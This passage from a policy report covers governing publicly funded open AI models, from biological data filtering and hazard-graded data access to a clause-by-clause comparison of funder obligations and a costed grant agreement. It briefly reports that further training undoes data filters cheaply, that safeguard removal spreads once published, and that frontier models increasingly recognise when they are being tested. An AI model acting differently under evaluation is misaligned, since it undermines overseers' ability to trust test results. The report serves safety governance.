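They also compared broad filters with narrow ones. In the second-largest model, removing only the proteins of viruses that infect humans took out 0.11 per cent of the training data. Removing all viral proteins and their close relatives took out 4.8 per cent, about 42 times as much, but the effect on predicting viral proteins was only 1.6 times as large. A developer who wants to keep as much biological data as possible could get most of the benefit from a small cut. The advantage of the broad filter grew with model size, so this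 may not hold for much larger models.

Further training undid the protection, restoring almost all the lost performance at every model size for less than $80 of computing time, even in the largest model. The cost rose steeply as the models grew, and the researchers think it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger ones. Their results differ from Rathi and Radford's on whether this cost also rises relative to that of the original training, so it would be unwise to rely on model size for protection.

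These experiments measured skill at modelling viral proteins, which is very different from the ability to cause an outbreak, and no accepted test connects the two. The researchers still treated their models as sensitive and withheld the weights, the removed data and the code for the further training. They published the paper because they thought funders and developers needed to know that filtering is not enough by itself.

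### Grading biological data by hazard

If further training can undo a filter, access to the removed data matters more. Most of the viral genomes left out of Evo 2's training data are in public databases, where anyone can download them without giving a name.

In February 2026, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield et al., 2026) proposed that governments, life-science funders and other organisations restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data. A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels, numbered 0 to 4. Despite the similar name, these are separate from laboratory biosafety levels, and the level of the laboratory that handles a virus doesn't determine the level of data about it.

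The grade depends on what a model could learn from the data. Suppose a laboratory makes hundreds of small changes to a virus and measures how each one affects its spread. A model trained on the genome alone would learn what the virus looks like, but one trained on the measurements could learn which changes make a virus more transmissible, so the measurements would get a higher grade. Most biological data would stay at level 0, open to everyone, and the controls would become stricter with each level. They would apply mainly to new data, since nobody can recall what others have already copied. *Bioinfohazards*, an interview with Pannu on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, puts the restricted share of biological data at about 1 per cent.

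Researchers already accept controls of this kind for medical records. In Britain's OpenSAFELY system, they analyse patients' data inside a secure environment and take away only the results. A laboratory could use restricted virus data in the same way, and could train a model there, though someone would have to decide whether the laboratory could take the trained model out. "Legitimate researchers should have access," Pannu told Axios, but she objects to posting such data where nobody can track who downloads it. She also pointed out that developers have no expert guidance on which data are risky, so they have to guess what to exclude.

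The proposal has less explicit support than some headlines suggest. More than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data that could help people use AI to make biological weapons. They were connected with a 2025 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar meeting, where biologists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering. Iraola Iribarren (2026), in *Experts warn open access bio-data could help AI design dangerous pathogens*, reported their call for safeguards alongside the new proposal. But the researchers endorsed the general idea a year before the five levels were published, so their signatures don't show that they agree with this way of grading.

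The protein experiments offer some support. Maiwald and colleagues found that leaving out one group of viruses had little effect on a model's skill with the others, so models seem to need data on the particular viruses. If the same is true of new measurements, restricting them could keep an ability out of reach for some time. Maiwald and one co-author, Oliver Crook, also helped write the companion paper on the five levels, so it would be useful for a team with no stake in the proposal to repeat the test.

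### The case for open data

Bloomfield and colleagues agree that open data have generally served science and society well, and they want governments to review any restriction regularly. Defenders of open data worry about how even a narrow restriction would affect the response to an emergency. In January 2020, scientists posted the genome of the new coronavirus online, and vaccine designers began work within days. In the blog post *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia researcher who admires the proposal asks how its levels would have worked then.

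A genome alone might have remained open, or moved quickly through an emergency exception. The harder case came later in the pandemic, when laboratories measured which mutations helped new variants escape antibodies. Health agencies needed those results to decide whether vaccines still worked, but the proposal treats this kind of measurement as most sensitive. A three-week wait for approval is a serious loss during an outbreak, though only a minor nuisance in a quiet year. The proposal does discuss outbreaks, but a written exception helps only if the staff who grant it are available at once.

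GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences, requires users to identify themselves and accept terms. Scientists still shared millions of coronavirus genomes through it, but some complained that its managers had cut off their access without a clear explanation. Registration alone evidently doesn't have to prevent rapid sharing, but whoever controls access needs clear rules and an appeals process. Laboratories in poorer countries would need these protections most, since they often supply the samples and have the least influence over a database run from abroad.

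Grading data by ability is also difficult. Judging what a model would learn from a dataset takes an expert, and perhaps an experiment as expensive as Maiwald's, whereas a clerk can check whether a virus is on a list. The proposers discussed this difficulty with Lawfare. Officials who are unsure may choose the stricter level to be safe, so the restricted share could gradually grow well beyond 1 per cent. Funders would also have to change their rules, because many now require grantees to share data as widely as possible.

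### Do the rules on biology experiments reach Evo 2?

The American rules on dangerous biology mostly don't apply to a model like Evo 2. Executive Order 14292, which led to the July 2026 policy, defines dangerous gain-of-function research as "scientific research on an infectious agent or toxin" that makes it more harmful or more transmissible. Training a model on DNA sequences is not research on an infectious agent. The July policy's ban also doesn't cover most purely computational work, and the 2024 policy, which included voluntary review of such models, was not yet in force when Arc released Evo 2.

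Arc's university partners take federal money, so they would now have to assess even charity-funded work like Evo 2. A computer model doesn't meet the definition they would use, so the rules would apply only once a laboratory proposed to make a dangerous virus designed with the model.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than for other models. Training Evo 2 took about 22 times as many operations as the biological threshold. Under the order, its developers might have had to tell the government about their safety tests, though not to seek approval. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before Evo 2's release.

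The EU's AI Act probably doesn't cover Evo 2 either. Training Evo 2 took far more than the European Commission's threshold of 10²³ operations, but the model generates DNA rather than language, images or video, so it would probably not count as a general-purpose model.

CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* calls existing biosecurity measures ill-equipped for threats involving AI, and recommends safeguards on models and stronger oversight of DNA synthesis. Funders can set their own conditions without waiting for either. Under CEPI's current rules, for instance, Arc would have had to justify making Evo 2 fully open before it received any money.

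## The obligations compared clause by clause

CEPI is unusual in asking AI developers about misuse before it pays them. The table compares ten of the cases on eight kinds of clause. "Binding" means that a law, a treaty or a funder's terms oblige the recipient. "Voluntary" means that the developer does it without any known obligation, and "not found" means that the documents listed under the table show neither. "Release" means delivering help to a state for the IAEA, and publishing results or tools for the other funders outside AI.

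| Clause | BLOOM | Apertus | OLMo | OpenEuroLLM | Korean contest | Evo 2 | US biology, 2026 | CEPI | IAEA | CERN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on purpose (some aims or uses forbidden) | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Binding | Not found | Not found | Binding | Not found | Binding | Binding |
| Named hazards | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Not found | Not found | Voluntary | Binding | Binding | Binding | Not found |
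| Who decides on release | Voluntary | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Binding | Binding | Binding |
| Safety test or risk review | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Not found | Binding | Voluntary | Binding | Binding | Binding | Not found |
| Outside reviewer | Not found | Voluntary | Voluntary | Binding | Binding | Not found | Binding | Binding | Binding | Not found |
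| Duties after release | Not found | Voluntary | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Binding | Not found |
| Sanction for a safety breach | Not found | Not found | Not found | Binding | Not found | Not found | Binding | Binding | Binding | Binding |
| Published safety findings | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Not found | Not found | Voluntary | Binding | Not found | Binding | Not found |

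For the AI projects, "not found" refers to these documents:

- BLOOM: BigScience's charter, history and technical paper, and the GENCI and CNRS announcements
- Apertus: the technical report and CSCS's announcement
- OLMo: NSF's solicitation and award abstract, and Ai2's research principles
- OpenEuroLLM: the standard Digital Europe agreement, the Prelude announcement and the project page
- Korean contest: the published scoring
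- Evo 2: Arc's two statements

For the other funders, the documents compared are the July 2026 policy, CEPI's two forms and its agreement with CureVac, and CERN's convention. None of these is a signed funding agreement for an AI project, so funders may require more than they publish.

Outside AI, 22 of the 32 cells are binding. For the six AI projects, only 5 of 48 are binding and 19 are voluntary. These counts don't measure quality. The Swiss team's voluntary tests were far more thorough than South Korea's compulsory benchmark.

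The AI projects rarely combine tests with penalties. OpenEuroLLM is subject to a penalty but doesn't have to test for dangerous abilities. The developers of Apertus, OLMo and Evo 2 ran tests, though they would have faced no known penalty for skipping them. South Korea tests its teams, but a poor safety result loses them only a few points.

BLOOM is the only AI project with public information on who decides whether to release a model, and it comes from an interview rather than a rule. Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers from 14 open projects for *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*. They report that Hugging Face's chief scientific officer had the final say in BigScience, the project that built BLOOM, and this presumably included the release. A developer from another group complained to them that BigScience's committees were slow and produced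 compromises, which is an argument for letting one person decide. American biology has a similar gap, since its review body can stop an experiment but can't veto a finished paper. CERN's convention avoids the question by requiring publication.

Only the IAEA imposes binding duties after release, because its inspectors can return to a reactor. American biologists must report a dangerous result within 24 hours, but that duty covers their own research and not what readers do with the published paper.

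We found none of the obligations compared here in the published part of the call for India's programme, the press release and terms for the British computing offer, or the launch coverage of Current AI. The Open Technology Fund does better because it requires audits, though they don't cover misuse.

### Why clauses from other fields fit AI badly

Copying a model costs almost nothing, so a sanction can punish the developer but can't affect the copies. Easy copying also changes which attackers a funder should worry about. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes four groups of attackers, from ordinary users to organisations with a developer's resources. Ordinary users don't need to know how to remove a model's safeguards, because a professional team can do it once and publish the result. By contrast, each person who downloads a dangerous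 biological sequence still has to do the laboratory work. A funder of open models should therefore find out what the most skilled group could make from the weights, and assume that everyone else will have it soon afterwards.

AI also has no scarce material that an inspector could weigh after release. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers could instead look for modified copies on public sites, study how people abuse similar hosted models, and exchange warnings with other developers. Developers could also build a hidden mark into the model or its output, but such marks are hard to preserve once users can alter the weights. These methods will find some misuse but can't establish that none is happening, whereas an inspector who counts all the plutonium can come close.

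The third difference is when the hazard can be identified. A biologist who proposes to make a virus more transmissible has described the hazard in the application, but a consortium that proposes a better general model hasn't, because the hazard depends on the model's abilities across many tasks, which nobody can measure until after training. Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model when OpenAI tested it on practical biology knowledge relevant to weapons.

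Even then the results may be inconclusive. In February 2026, after extensive tests, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction, according to Zhang. Tse and colleagues want developers to estimate before training how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards, a difference that tends to grow with model size. They also want new tests after any material change to the data, training methods, tools or form of release. An AI funder therefore has to expect to decide again after training, whereas a biology funder can approve a plan once and then watch for surprises.

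### The dispute over marginal risk

How much of this a public developer needs to do depends largely on marginal risk. Tse and colleagues make the best case for light duties. They argue that a model adds minimal risk if it only repeats abilities that are already cheap and easy to get, and they would set duties by comparing a model with the most capable closed models. A model ahead of them would need the most intensive tests and an outside audit, one level with them would need standard tests, and one well behind would need only simplified tests and self-governance. Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, developed the framework with Z.ai, which publishes open models and would benefit from light rules.

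Anthropic takes a similar view, though it sells closed models and so has the opposite commercial interest. It wants mandatory testing of all "sufficiently capable" models, open or closed. In July 2026 it welcomed industry proposals that would entirely exempt less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. Under either approach, few duties would apply to Apertus, OLMo and Prelude.

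The main reply is that developers often assume a model adds little risk without measuring it. Zhang notes that the comparison needs an agreed baseline, which is hard to establish, and Tse and colleagues concede that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically. The choice of baseline can also understate the risk an open model adds. If a closed model can answer the same dangerous question but its operator blocks the answer and closes the attacker's account, the attacker doesn't really have that ability yet.

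Opponents of light duties worry about accumulation. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which governments commissioned from independent experts, compares the problem to a frog in slowly heating water. If each release is judged only against the one before, many small increases can lead to an unacceptable risk that nobody ever approved. Suppose a funder allows each release to add up to 3 per cent to the existing risk. After 20 releases at that limit, the risk would be

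1.03²⁰ ≈ 1.81

times its original level. The report's remedy is to fix a tolerable level of risk first and then compare each release with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats the warning about small increases.

There are two good replies to the accumulation argument. First, the 2025 report itself acknowledges that better defences could keep marginal risk low even as models improve. Second, risk accumulates only if each release adds some, and a model that trails existing open models in every relevant way adds none, even if twenty like it are released. The argument is therefore strongest against the companies that lead in open models, and it applies to a public model only where that model is ahead, perhaps in a neglected language or a scientific speciality.

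Another argument for stricter duties is that public bodies set norms. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) thought OpenAI's 2025 delay of an open model for safety testing might set a precedent. They also give a counterexample, in which Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 because of weapons risks, while DeepSeek published an open model with higher scores on general benchmarks. They acknowledge that those benchmarks didn't measure the risks Anthropic was worried about. One developer's caution doesn't bind another, but other developers did copy BLOOM's licence, so a publicly supported project can influence later ones, at least in their written terms. A ministry has more influence than one developer because it writes the terms for many developers.

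The two sides also disagree about whether openness makes defence easier. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) summarises a July letter from 32 companies and industry groups, including NVIDIA, Microsoft and OpenAI. The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Brookings adds that a closed model's safeguards can stop defenders from using it to find and repair security flaws. Anthropic doubts that defenders will always benefit more. It worries that people could use a capable model to weaponise a virus quickly, while a vaccine would take years. Both sides could be right, since a software company can often repair a flaw in days. A funder would do better to judge the balance field by field.

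For most publicly funded models today, the marginal-risk argument justifies lighter tests but not skipping them, because a consortium needs some test to know whether its model trails others in biology or computer attacks. A funder should set a fixed limit alongside the comparison, so that a dangerous release elsewhere doesn't automatically make the next one acceptable.

### Open by default, or open after a test?

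Linåker and colleagues recommend "public money, public AI", a principle under which governments would require publicly funded AI researchers to release their data, code, models and documentation under permissive licences. The current mix of licences makes reuse and collaboration harder, and taxpayers would get more from work that anyone can build on.

Safety hardly came up in the four researchers' interviews, apart from copyright and data licensing, and they call this absence "striking". They want governments to support open safety tools and learn from developers' existing practices, but they don't explain what should happen if a funded model fails a safety test. They also chose mostly successful, well-known projects, and one of the researchers works for Hugging Face, which hosts open models.

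*Beyond the Binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, was published in July 2025 and reached a wider research audience in February 2026. Özcan and colleagues want openness to depend on demonstrated safety. Most models could remain open. For more dangerous models with a clear scientific benefit, researchers could apply to be vetted and then download the weights, much as they now apply for medical data from UK Biobank. Other people could use a model in a controlled environment without getting its weights. If no form of release is safe, the developer should withhold the model.

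They don't define the test results that would separate these tiers. Tse and colleagues are slightly more specific, with three zones. A model is green, and can be fully open, if its risk would remain acceptable even after someone removed its safeguards. A yellow model gets a staged or restricted release, and the developer suspends the release of a red one. They cite Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 as an example of staging, since security partners tested it before the weights were released. Anthropic researchers nevertheless found the safeguards on the released model weak. Careful staging is therefore not enough if the developer also decides when the model may move to the next stage.

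The two proposals conflict most directly over models in the middle, or yellow, zone. A developer whose grant requires permissive publication can't also limit the weights to vetted researchers, as the yellow zone requires. Vetting also conflicts with the definition of open source, because one of its ten points, according to Mozilla, bans discrimination against persons or groups.

Linåker and colleagues want training data published, but Özcan and colleagues warn that publishing data and code with the weights makes it easier to retrain a model for harm, and they want funders to pay for research into which components add the most risk. Publishing the data probably adds little risk for the general models discussed so far, but could add much more for a biology model trained on sensitive laboratory measurements.

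In September 2026, American advocates called for more open models, which makes this conflict more urgent. The Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) supports a statement in which the Open Forum for AI, a university-led group, asks for more investment and collaboration. The post argues that open models increase competition through lower costs and local control, but it doesn't propose a safety condition.

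*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes that the federal government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. The government would pay only on delivery and take no shares in the companies. Hedlin argues that leaving the field to China would spread less safe models, and that America could distribute better safeguards through its own releases.

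This could be a strong incentive to make open models safer if the safety standard is demanding and someone independent applies it. But developers would stand to gain enormous sums by passing. Hedlin also wants models at the frontier, so the argument that public models add little risk because they trail the frontier would not apply. A government that bought such models would need the tiers that *Beyond the Binary* proposes, including the possibility of paying for a model and not publishing it.

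The American government is already paying for open models on a smaller scale. In August the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative with the company Arcee AI to build models for science, including biology. It invites outsiders to contribute data, tests and expertise, and each offer goes through five stages of review: scientific fit, rights and handling, readiness, technical integration and final selection. No stage is specifically for misuse, though reviewers might consider it under handling. The department's *About Genesis-Science-1* leaves evaluation and deployment controls to the institution that uses the model. That is reasonable when the user is a national laboratory, but not when someone downloads the weights to cause harm.

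A funder could reconcile many of these obligations by making openness the default and allowing exceptions. The grant would require a permissive licence for everything that passes an agreed test, and specify in advance what the developer must deliver if the model fails the test.

### A grant agreement for the 70-billion-parameter model

The hypothetical ministry from the first section could write such a grant with five borrowed clauses. The costs below are rough and assume $1,000 for a day of a specialist's time and $2 per chip-hour, the rate used earlier to estimate the cost of the final training run at just under $9 million.

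The agreement begins with a hazard list. The consortium must assess whether the model would make it materially easier to attack computer systems, develop biological or chemical weapons, or manipulate people on a large scale. The list follows the July 2026 American biology policy in naming dangerous outcomes rather than forbidden subjects, and it takes its hazards from the red lines that Tse and colleagues use. Writing the list and updating it during the grant might take 40 days and cost $40,000. The list wouldn't help with a hazard that nobody thought to include, just as BLOOM's thirteen restrictions omit computer attacks.

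The second clause forbids the main training run until a panel has approved the plan. The rule that risky work can't start before approval comes from the 2024 American policy, and the questions about data filters, tests and budgets come from CEPI's AI form. Five reviewers working for six days would cost $30,000, and a filter might add $90,000 in computing. The ministry must schedule this review before it reserves the machine, because 4,000 idle chips cost $192,000 a day. The panel could still miss an ability that the model develops only during training, and someone could later restore knowledge that the filter removed.

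The next obligation is an outside test of the finished model. The precedent is Apertus, whose developers gave outside specialists versions altered to remove the refusal behaviour. The ministry would make this compulsory. It would also require full access to the weights and tests of versions deliberately trained to do harm, as Tse and colleagues demand. Four specialists working for eight weeks would cost $160,000, and computing worth 1 per cent of the final run would bring the total to about $250,000.

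A good test result wouldn't prove the model was safe. Tse and colleagues warn that frontier models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Users may also connect the model to tools the testers never tried. Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* also argues that nobody can judge safety from the model alone, because the surrounding system affects the risk.

The agreement then names one official who decides whether to publish, delay, restrict or withhold the model. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends risk checks at each major decision to proceed, and clear responsibility for them. The 2024 biology policy, which left the final decision to a senior official, is a model for the role. The ministry's official should work outside the office that runs the AI programme, have a deputy,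 and give written reasons within two weeks of receiving the results.

This clause must also cover intermediate versions of a model, because OpenEuroLLM put some versions of Prelude online before training had finished. It would take 20 days' work and cost about $20,000. It wouldn't stop an official from giving in to a minister who wants a national model released before an election, but written reasons would make that easier to discover.

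The last clause, on incident reporting, requires the consortium to tell the ministry within 24 hours if a test reveals an unexpected dangerous ability, or if the consortium receives a credible report of misuse after release. The deadline comes from the July 2026 biology policy. Özcan and colleagues also recommend national systems for collecting and analysing AI incidents, so the ministry should pass on what it learns. A half-time post to handle reporting for three years after release would take about 330 days of work and cost about $330,000. Misuse that nobody notices would still go unreported, and reporting wouldn't recall the copies that people already have.

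In thousands of dollars, the five clauses would cost:

40 + 120 + 250 + 20 + 330 = 760

This is about 9 per cent of the cost of the final run, and a smaller share of the whole grant. Nearly half of this amount pays for reporting after release, when the grant may have ended, so the ministry needs to set that money aside at the start. It must also pay one of its own staff to read the reports, or the clause could fail as NIH's condition on EcoHealth did.

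The payment terms can support or undermine all of these clauses. The ministry should withhold the last fifth of the grant until the outside testers have delivered their results, then pay it regardless of what they found. If the consortium had to publish the weights to get the money, it would have a financial reason to dispute every bad finding. Once the official approves the model, the consortium publishes it under Apache 2.0, as Linåker and colleagues would want. If the official restricts it, the consortium runs a hosted service for approved users instead. The agreement has to budget for that service before anyone knows whether it will be needed.
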